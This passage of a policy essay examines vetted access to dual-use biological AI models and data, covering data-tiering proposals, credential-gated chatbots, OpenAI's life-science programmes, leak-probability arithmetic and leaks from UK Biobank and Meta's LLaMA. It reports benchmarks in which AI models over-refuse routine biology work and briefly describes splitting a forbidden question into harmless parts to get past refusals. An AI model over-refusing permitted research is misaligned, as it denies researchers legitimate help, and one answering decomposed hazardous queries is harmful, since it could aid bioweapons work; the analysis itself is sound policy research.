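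Once approved, the postdoc generates many sequences that resemble coronavirus proteins. The screening software flags them, a reviewer checks the vaccine project, and the work continues. If the postdoc later starts designing proteins for an unrelated virus, the host can ask why. The model's owner would see none of this activity if the postdoc had downloaded the model.

A postdoc with the same job, papers and supervisor who planned to cause harm would probably pass both sets of entry checks. Hosting gives the owner a second chance to catch the misuse if it looks different from vaccine research, but with a tool this close to the design of a pathogen, the two may look the same.

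### Controlling the data that makes a tool dangerous

Anyone who fails these checks might try to train an equivalent model, for which they would need suitable data. This is the reason for the Biosecurity Data Levels proposed in the journal *Science* in February 2026. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper, sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

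| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity |
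| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening before access |

For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work in secure environments that keep the raw data in place.

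Some evidence suggests that limiting a biological model's training data limits what it can do. The developers of two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Euronews (2026) reports that Evo 2's team did this partly to prevent the model's use for bioweapons. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said on LinkedIn that developers currently have to guess which data to exclude. With an agreed classification, they would not have to guess.

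The controls would apply only to newly created data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, nobody can recall dangerous data once it is on the open web. But exempting existing data leaves a large gap. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The result supports their claim that data gives a model its abilities, but it also shows that someone who has the data a developer left out can undo the developer's precautions. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* makes the second point about open models in general.

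Bloomfield and colleagues' reply depends on their assumption that the greatest danger comes from measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how a mutation affects its spread. Producing such data takes money and expertise, so controls on future datasets could still keep valuable data from people who would misuse it. However, they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences prove to be enough, they would have to revise the levels, and the exemption for existing data would matter much more.

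Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but the earliest data might come from a laboratory that doesn't yet know an outbreak has begun.

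Feldman and colleagues' scheme relies on trust in institutions, but Bloomfield and colleagues worry that self-regulating bodies are not objective enough about their own research, and propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules. Scientists would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues include the deadline because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data. The rules would cover private companies as well as government grantees. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts something similar.

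### Matching credentials to answers

A general chatbot can explain both recipes and virology protocols, so its owner can't assign it a single risk level. Wybitul proposes sorting its answers into categories with different access requirements. In the pathogen biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an identity check, and detailed answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category while the model is producing the answer. If the user lacks the credential, the system can refuse and explain how to get it, or log the exchange for review when the classification is uncertain.

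Wybitul proposes that chatbots refuse sensitive questions by default, including ones that look ordinary, until users prove who they are. This would make it harder to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Without this check, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to change a virus so that it avoids immune detection, yet answer ten ordinary questions that together give the same information.

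A milder version should be easier to accept. The company could offer verification only where the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate researchers could then get their answers, and nobody would lose anything they have now. Safety would suffer only if the wrong people passed the check.

Marshall and colleagues put 542 questions to 52 AI models between April and July 2026, and their results show why researchers might want vetted access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous questions, 96.4 percent, but answered the smallest share of harmless ones, 76.3 percent. Most of its mistaken refusals concerned subjects close to the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues recommend refusing the most dangerous material to nearly everyone, answering harmless questions for everyone, and opening a middle category, which includes general methods of virus engineering, to verified scientists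 under institutional oversight.

They nonetheless list shared credentials and spoofing (faked credentials) among the unsolved problems. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user, but the check happens only once, so it wouldn't detect a verified biologist later lending the account to a student. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hardware keys for sensitive data, and these would make casual sharing less convenient. They also propose monitoring how each person types and moves the cursor, though this needs months of data on every user and would intrude on privacy. For Wybitul, the main value of a cheap identity check is that it deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. It can do that even if the biologist lends out the account, because the trail still leads to the biologist, who has to explain what happened.

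Requiring credentials also excludes some legitimate researchers. A computational biologist who never handles live viruses may have no reason to hold a biosafety certificate, and some countries may not issue an equivalent. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people in countries without suitable certificates, but this again relies on the reviewer's judgment, which the credential was meant to replace.

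The scheme also needs other companies to cooperate, because a person who fails one company's check can ask another company's model. Marshall and colleagues therefore call for a minimum standard across the industry. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model they tested, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, though they did not assess whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone.

### OpenAI's life-science programmes

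OpenAI already runs vetted access on a commercial scale. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block weapons-related material, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The idea is close to Wybitul's, except that OpenAI starts by vetting the organisation.

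In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research that helps with tasks such as analysing proteins and planning experiments. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the first customers included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute. OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security and governance. Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, companies with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply, but only approved users get access.

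Eligibility has widened quickly. In May, OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In September it ended the research preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). On 15 October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. The postdoc at the small university might now get access, although the application covers the whole laboratory.

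This expansion answers part of the complaint that vetting favours rich companies. It also gives OpenAI more people to watch, and the company has a commercial interest in approving paying customers. Bloomfield and colleagues' argument for a neutral referee applies here too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists trust-based access as one safeguard, alongside separate ones for the model's behaviour and for biological and chemical risks. The programme is less than eight months old, too new to show whether approved users will keep their access to themselves.

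## The case that restriction only delays spread or costs too much

Critics of controlled access make two different arguments. According to the delay view, restricted tools eventually leak or somebody rebuilds them, but restriction is still useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. According to the open-science view, restriction does more harm to science, fairness and defence than to the people who would misuse the tools. Supporters of the delay view might support strict vetting for a year or two, while those of the open-science view would want a specific reason to restrict a tool at all.

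### Buying time for defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on AI models become less practical as more organisations can afford to build their own. It cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

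A control can also fail before anyone builds an equivalent. Meta gave its Llama model to researchers who asked for it, and the model leaked online a week later. Bernardi and colleagues add that controls block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model may hinder terrorists, but it also hinders students and people who fight diseases.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, which means reducing the harm a tool does once people have it. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train staff to recognise fraud, and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. They still support some restriction, and recommend that companies widen access to their most advanced models in stages so that everyone else has longer to adapt.

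Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, not the best one, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, Toner argues, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner would accept a limited delay and use it for measures such as screening DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and helping power grid operators improve their security.

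The argument that restriction only delays spread fits AI models better than the nuclear stockpile codes, because those codes rely on old test records, which don't get cheaper to reproduce each year.

Delay helps little if defenders don't know what is coming. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the effectiveness of society's defences depends on the time between a company telling governments about a dangerous ability and malicious people acquiring it. A company that keeps the ability secret delays defenders as well as attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving defenders AI security tools first, since attackers who got them first could cause billions of dollars in damage. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, so this version of the delay argument still requires vetting to work for at least a while.

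Defenders may also need more time than restriction can give them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that critical infrastructure can run on outdated software for years or decades, because operators can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Many viruses still have no cure. If a hospital needs ten years to replace its systems, a one-year delay won't protect it. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short and that AI-aided attacks could do huge damage anyway.

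### How the number of holders affects the risk

Simple arithmetic shows why many people expect leaks. Suppose n people hold copies of a tool, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1 percent, or one leak a year for every thousand holders. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate even for MCNP.

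| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within ten years | Average wait for the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 20 years |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | 2 years |
| 5,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | 10 weeks |

To make a leak no more likely with 5,000 holders than with 50, the owner would have to make each holder a hundred times less likely to leak the tool. That would be hard to achieve with a licence agreement. RSICC sends out thousands of copies of MCNP in some years, so a popular code may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

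Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the 2025 National Academies workshop, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." He concluded that tiered access would be very difficult to implement effectively. The table suggests that this is too pessimistic for small groups. An owner who gives copies to 50 careful people can't control what they do, but may still go many years without a leak.

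The formula's first assumption is that holders leak independently. In practice, colleagues often share a server, and one break-in can expose every copy on it. Suppose the 5,000 holders work at 50 institutions, each with one shared server, and the tool can leak only through a break-in. If each server has a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in each year, the yearly risk of a leak is 5 percent instead of 99 percent. Each holder is as likely to lose a copy as before, but the overall risk is lower because copies are lost in groups of a hundred.

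Holders also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 are careless and each has a 4 percent chance of leaking the tool in a year, while the other 4,900 each have a 0.02 percent chance. The average is still about 0.1 percent, and a leak is still almost certain. If vetting could identify and exclude the careless 100, who are 2 percent of applicants, the yearly risk of a leak would fall to about 62 percent. That is a real improvement, but the risk is still high. Vetting might also miss the most dangerous applicants, because someone who plans to pass the tool on has a strong reason to apply and to look respectable.

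The formula gives the chance of a first leak, which matters most when one leak makes the tool available to everyone, as roughly happened with Llama. If a leak only gives a copy to one more laboratory, the expected number of leaks, n × p, is a better measure. That is five a year for 5,000 holders and one every 20 years for 50. The unlicensed use of MCNP in Iran may be an example of this slower spread. Slow spread can still speed up, because the new holders have signed no licence and can make their own copies.

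If a substitute for the tool will appear next year, only the risk of a leak before then matters. With 50 holders, there is a 95 percent chance that the tool won't leak in that time.

### The open-science view

The open-science speakers at the National Academies workshop took moderate positions. Anthony Gitter, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs, and credited openness with helping biological AI tools advance quickly. Richard Sever, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, favoured research that is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Girish Patangay, of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, warned against overly burdensome checks on legitimate research. Patangay also noted that computational work is easy to move, so someone who dislikes one country's controls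 can set up in another.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argue more broadly against restricting AI models. They object that restrictions meant to stop a few criminals burden companies and ordinary users, who have done nothing wrong. They also expect the burden to grow, because a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would eventually have to license models, ban some open ones and perhaps control where researchers can work.

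Opponents of restriction find their best evidence in computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers can use them, but defenders have gained a great deal from them because they know their own systems better. By contrast, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, treating it as a munition (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

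Encryption is a favourable example, though, because its main use is defensive. By contrast, a vaccine developer could learn from a model that designs more transmissible viruses, but would need months or years to turn that knowledge into protection. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put obstacles there instead. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger from AI-assisted hacking and that restricting advanced models might help, but they don't think the help would last more than a few months.

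### Measured costs: refusals of legitimate work

The best measurements concern AI models that refuse legitimate requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom project might. One hazardous task looked like an ordinary request to produce a protein, but the attached file contained a toxin's sequence.

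In tests of 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent for routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent for hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from filters that stop a request before the model can reason about it. For example, the filter blocked 40 percent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4 percent. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen" and to miss dangers in the attached data.

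*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Some models refused almost nothing, and one refused 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20, the best at refusing the riskier prompts while answering the harmless ones, ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions of Opus at telling the three risk levels apart, and no better at refusing the riskiest prompts.

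Both studies probably exaggerate how much refusals affect a typical biologist. Wintermute and colleagues chose many routine tasks because they contained alarming words, and they don't claim that an ideal model would accept every one. Both teams also work at companies that apply AI to biology and would probably benefit from more permissive models. But the tasks resemble what vaccine and antitoxin researchers do, so refusals do hinder those researchers, and an agent that refuses one step of a long analysis can ruin the whole job.

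These refusals result from filtering requests without knowing who sent them. They don't show how much of a burden vetting would be, and vetting might reduce them. Wintermute and colleagues themselves write that a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

### Exclusion by nationality

The clearest recent example of exclusion by nationality began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

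Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners for Mythos on 26 June, and that international access to Fable returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The length of the shutdown is well documented, but most evidence of the damage is testimony. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop work partway through a task. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reports that more than 50 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter warning that the order could weaken defenders. The signatories were well placed to judge, but a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during those weeks would be stronger evidence. CEPA, a think tank, says that European and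 Asian customers now want less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese models, and sales figures would test both this prediction and CEPA's claim.

The security benefit is also disputed. Anthropic said that the method behind the order had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Its account needs some caution because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the method exposed much more, including the ability to discover unknown flaws and write working attacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, conclude more generally that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

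The episode is a poor test of vetting itself, because RSICC records every customer's citizenship and could have excluded foreigners without cutting off Americans. A well-prepared owner can therefore avoid much of the disruption, but the researchers it excludes still lose access.

### Costs known mainly from testimony

Evidence on approval delays is limited. The figures of two weeks for a student's MCNP request and months for some human genetic data leave out researchers who gave up or never applied. Approved users can also lose time because of someone else's leak. Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) describes one such case, in which UK Biobank temporarily suspended its research platform.

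James Diggans, of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told the National Academies workshop how a review can become too strict. Twist and Microsoft had found that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some of the software that screens DNA orders, and they asked experts what they could safely publish. The experts disagreed widely. Diggans said the most cautious reviewers can have the most influence in such cases, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. This is one person's account of one paper, but the same thing could happen wherever every reviewer has a veto.

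Workshop participants also worried that small organisations lack the staff for thorough risk reviews, but nobody there estimated how many such groups restrictions had kept out. Nick Sofroniew, whose company EvolutionaryScale made ESM3, acknowledged that leaving out viral data had made the model less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines, but did not say how many projects were harmed.

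Restriction also makes results harder to check, as the two refusal studies illustrate. Weidener and colleagues published all their prompts, so anyone who pays for access to the models can repeat the experiment. Wintermute and colleagues published two example tasks and restricted access to the full set for understandable biosecurity reasons, so most readers have to take their refusal rates on trust.

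### How supporters of vetting reply

Supporters of vetting answer that they want to restrict very little. Jamie Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told the National Academies workshop that tiered access would leave low-risk tools open. If so, a company that refuses an ordinary protein question has probably put it in the wrong tier, and critics should not count the refusal against the tiered frameworks.

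Better filters may also reduce this burden on legitimate researchers. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens plans to write or edit genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, and its developers calculate that the true refusal rate for plans like these is probably no higher than about 1 percent. However, they built the plans from fixed templates, and they had to correct two wrongful refusals that depended on how a request was worded. The result also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the system would catch.

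Another reply is that releasing a tool by mistake is more serious than restricting it by mistake, because the owner can lift a restriction later but can't take back a release. This favours caution when the danger is uncertain, but it doesn't justify restricting everything forever, since the research lost in the meantime can't be recovered either.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, questioned whether openness should remain the default. Dangerous biology has become cheaper and available to many more people, so Imperiale thinks scientists should weigh the benefits and risks again. Imperiale also defended imperfect controls, arguing that several layers of them can together stop most misuse. This defense is partly consistent with the view that restriction only delays spread. A control that some people can evade may still be worth having if it stops people with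 few resources and slows down the rest.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much research a society should give up to prevent a rare disaster. Much of it, though, depends on five matters of fact:

- **Approved users.** If they almost never pass on copies or lend their accounts, p is small and even a large group can keep a tool confined for years.
- **Affiliates.** If resellers, contractors and partner organisations share tools without telling the owner, the real number of holders is larger than the owner's list.
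- **Hosting.** If owners can keep the files on their own servers, the number of copies falls to one or a few. This helps only if thieves can't steal those copies and users can't get the same benefit from shared accounts or saved outputs.
- **Recall.** If an owner can disable or recover a leaked copy, one leak need not end confinement.
- **Substitutes.** If unrestricted equivalents appear within months, even perfect security buys only months. If they take decades, a leaky system of vetting may still be worth its costs.

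## Do approved researchers keep what they are given?

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers, has the best-documented record of leaks through approved users. It removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers before sharing the data with scientists around the world. Until 2024 it distributed data much as RSICC distributes MCNP, so its experience is a reasonable guide to what happens when thousands of vetted people hold copies of something they have agreed not to share.

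### How UK Biobank checks its users

Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, put the number of users at more than 22,000, in 60 countries. UK Biobank (2026) described its checks in a report that a board committee completed in June.

An institution must show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Each researcher needs a post at a recognised research organisation. Staff run background checks on the researcher and use sanctions-screening software to check the names of both the researcher and the institution. Applicants describe their project and confirm that it concerns health and serves the public interest. Ethicists review the applications, and the access committee refers some to a separate ethics committee.

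The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a three-year contract with non-negotiable terms. It forbids the institution to sell, give or disclose the data to anyone unauthorised, and requires the institution to delete the data when the project ends.

After approval, UK Biobank also requires each institution to report every year on who has access and whether it is following the contract. These are self-reports, but UK Biobank also compares publications with the approved project and checks whether their authors are on its list of registered researchers.

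Nationality has been the most contentious part of the vetting. According to Rocher and Morley, intelligence officials raised concerns in 2025 because one in five successful applications came from China. The British government approved the arrangement anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach* (2026), which cites reporting in The Guardian.

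### Data posted by accident

Scientific journals often require authors to publish the code behind their results. Many researchers post it on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and some upload the data too. In March 2026, The Guardian reported that one such file held millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

UK Biobank stressed that the files contained no names, but Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses using their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. The volunteer had willingly supplied those facts for the test, but friends, relatives and employers often know such things.

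Luc Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, has tracked the exposures and by April 2026 had counted 110 takedown notices from UK Biobank. The notices targeted 197 code repositories (online project folders) belonging to 170 developers, some of whom never had permission to use the data.

The count relies on copyright law. Someone whose material is posted on GitHub without permission can send a formal notice asking for its removal, and GitHub publishes these notices. An outsider can therefore count the notices without UK Biobank's help, but nothing comparable exists for MCNP.

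The count misses several kinds of leak. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* allows researchers to remove exposed data voluntarily, in which case there may be no notice. UK Biobank also searches GitLab, Gitee, Hugging Face and Zenodo, and removals from those sites would not appear in GitHub's archive. Files that people pass on by email or memory stick leave no public trace. The notices also don't show how many strangers copied the data before it was removed.

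The count could also include a few harmless repositories. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish artificial data to avoid seven-digit participant numbers, which resemble its own, so its scanning software probably raises some false alarms. Staff are supposed to catch these before anyone sends a notice.

### Why 170 out of 22,000 is not a leak rate

Dividing 170 by 22,000 gives about 0.8 percent, but this is not a reliable estimate of p, the yearly chance that an approved holder leaks, in the formula for how risk grows with the number of holders. Some of the 170 developers were never approved, so they are not among the 22,000, and many of the 22,000 may never have posted any code.

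The period is also wrong, because the 22,000 researchers have accumulated over the 14 years since UK Biobank opened to them in 2012. If each held data for three years, the length of a standard contract, 170 leaks would be about 0.26 percent per person per year. That is between two and three times the 0.1 percent used earlier for illustration, but three years is a guess at how long people kept their files.

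Counting projects instead of people gives a different rate again. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank sent data to more than 4,000 projects. If each of the 170 developers had worked on a different project, roughly 4 percent of projects would have leaked data. All these calculations count only leaks that UK Biobank noticed on one website and chose to pursue by legal notice, so the true figures could be much higher.

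The count shows that accidental exposure happened regularly among people who had passed the checks and whose institutions had signed the contract. A simulation code might leak this way less often, because a researcher who posts an MCNP input file has no reason to attach MCNP itself. But a researcher who wants to publish changes to the source code could easily expose the code by accident.

UK Biobank has responded with measures to stop researchers from accidentally posting its data online. It gave them until 30 April 2026 to search their old repositories and register their accounts on code-sharing sites. They must now run a checking tool before they post anything new on GitHub. UK Biobank's software scans public sites every day for patterns such as participant numbers, and AI agents then judge whether the data are real. Offenders risk a permanent ban. These measures should reduce how long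 leaked data stay public, but they can't retrieve copies that other people have already made.

### Copies that researchers pass on or never delete

An approved researcher who hands the data to a colleague leaves much less evidence than one who posts it in public. The unapproved developers in Rocher's count are a rare sign of such sharing, though the notices don't show how each of them got the data. Some may have received it from an approved colleague, while others may have copied a repository that someone else had exposed.

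Old copies make such sharing easier. UK Biobank estimates that about 1,500 institutions could download data before it restricted downloads in August 2024. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended. The committee does not make clear whether all 700 are among the 1,500. If they are, nearly half of the institutions that could download data have not confirmed deletion.

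Some of the 700 have probably deleted the data and ignored the reminders. The whole arrangement had relied on researchers' promise to delete the data, and the contract lets UK Biobank audit deletions. In June 2026, 14 years after the first downloads, the committee was still asking UK Biobank to check deletions systematically, by auditing a selection based on risk.

Claims of onward sharing are also hard to test. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate had secretly filmed members of a network promoting "race science" saying they had obtained UK Biobank data. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that 'race science' group accessed data* (2024), UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said an investigation had found no evidence that unapproved researchers could get the data. UK Biobank added that nobody could rely on the network's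 statements as fact, and suggested that the network had probably used summary statistics that anyone can download.

That explanation is plausible, since people who want to impress a visitor may well describe public statistics as secret data. The claim remains unproven, but UK Biobank's failure to find a leak is weak evidence that none occurred, because it had no reliable way to detect private sharing.

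In April 2026 an anonymous informant accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training and analysis for medical researchers, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to an approved project at Soochow University. It could not link the informant's sample dataset to any project, and by June it still did not know whether MUMDATA had handled or passed on any data beyond what was in its teaching materials.

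### The listings on Alibaba

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. Ian Murray, the technology minister, told the House of Commons that at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers, as DW reported.

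Staff could trace the listings because they were able to match the records, including the coded participant numbers, with what UK Biobank had supplied to each project. A few rows in a seller's screenshot were enough to identify a project, though not the person who had taken the file. The board's committee gave this account of the three listings:

| What the seller offered | Approved project to which UK Biobank traced it | Who took it out, according to the institution |
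|---|---|---|
| Health records for all participants | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who used a registered colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measures, with a screenshot of data | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset examined later: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and partners | Not known |
| Data including some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who used a registered researcher's account |

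Neither the postgraduate nor the temporary employee was registered with UK Biobank, so its staff had never vetted them. The committee does not explain whether colleagues lent them the accounts or failed to keep the accounts secure. It also warns that it relied heavily on what the institutions said and could verify little of it. A hospital that wants to keep its access has a reason to blame someone junior and unregistered, though nothing about the story is unusual.

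Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, the chief executive told participants that, according to the advice UK Biobank had received, no sales had been made. But Xianyu can't deliver data, so sellers use other channels such as cloud storage, and the marketplace might not know about a deal arranged privately. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the Tongji data, so at least one seller had data to deliver.

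UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the anonymous message.

### When the files left

The listings could in principle have come from old downloads, which would mean the failure came from giving researchers copies of the data. UK Biobank opened its hosted platform to all researchers in September 2021, but for almost three years they could also download most data other than whole genomes. In July 2024 it told them that new projects would have to use the platform. During August its supplier made the data files in existing projects non-downloadable. Researchers could still export their own results.

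The committee believes that in all three cases people modified tables of participant data on the platform and then exported them. It gives no dates, but the files probably left after work on the platform became compulsory, because before August 2024 a researcher could have downloaded such tables without disguising them as results.

That inference is not certain. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years and also had older downloads, and nobody has explained how data from two separate projects became connected with the protein listing. UK Biobank has obtained the platform's activity logs, which go back to mid-2024. They could include the missing dates, but the committee warns that they may be incomplete.

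### The investigations and the shutdown

The committee concluded that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data, and that managers had taken too long to inform the board and the participants. Its nine recommendations include a dedicated security team, a review of the access procedures and the removal of old downloads wherever possible.

medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, from a group that campaigns for medical privacy, calls the report neither comprehensive nor forensic. The committee did have an outside adviser and some external members, but it was a committee of UK Biobank's own board. Its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. Its report is most convincing where it admits failures, and less so where it judges that UK Biobank contained the incident rapidly.

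UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. The regulator asked UK Biobank for information and opened a separate criminal enquiry into whether a third party had broken data protection law. In June the committee reported no result from either, and the regulator does not appear to have announced one since. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026), ministers promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies.

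The government also asked UK Biobank to suspend the platform for everyone. On 23 April UK Biobank stopped all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers, telling them to expect access again in early May. Researchers then wrote to UK Biobank that they might miss deadlines for theses and conference papers, and milestones for funded research.

The platform stayed shut for much longer. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September and a six-month extension for every project. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had approved the platform but the government had not yet given permission. By December a staged reopening was under way, and the University of Manchester invited researchers to a meeting about it and about what they could take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec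 meeting*, 2026).

Under the reopening plan, institutions get access only after they have completed their training and annual reports and confirmed that they deleted the data from finished projects. This gives UK Biobank leverage similar to what RSICC has over returning customers, but neither has that leverage over people who never come back.

### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also supply it to others, so Meta could not stop the spread by shutting down one server.

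Nobody has publicly established who leaked the weights. An approved researcher may have posted them deliberately or shared them with a friend who posted them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, so the leaker could also have been an impostor. Better identity checks would have helped only in that last case.

LLaMA spread much faster than UK Biobank's data, probably because so many hobbyists wanted a powerful model to run at home. Even a group of 50 careful holders might leak a tool within days if thousands of people were asking for a copy. The yearly chance of a leak therefore depends on both the demand for the tool and the character of its users.

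### Wen Ho Lee

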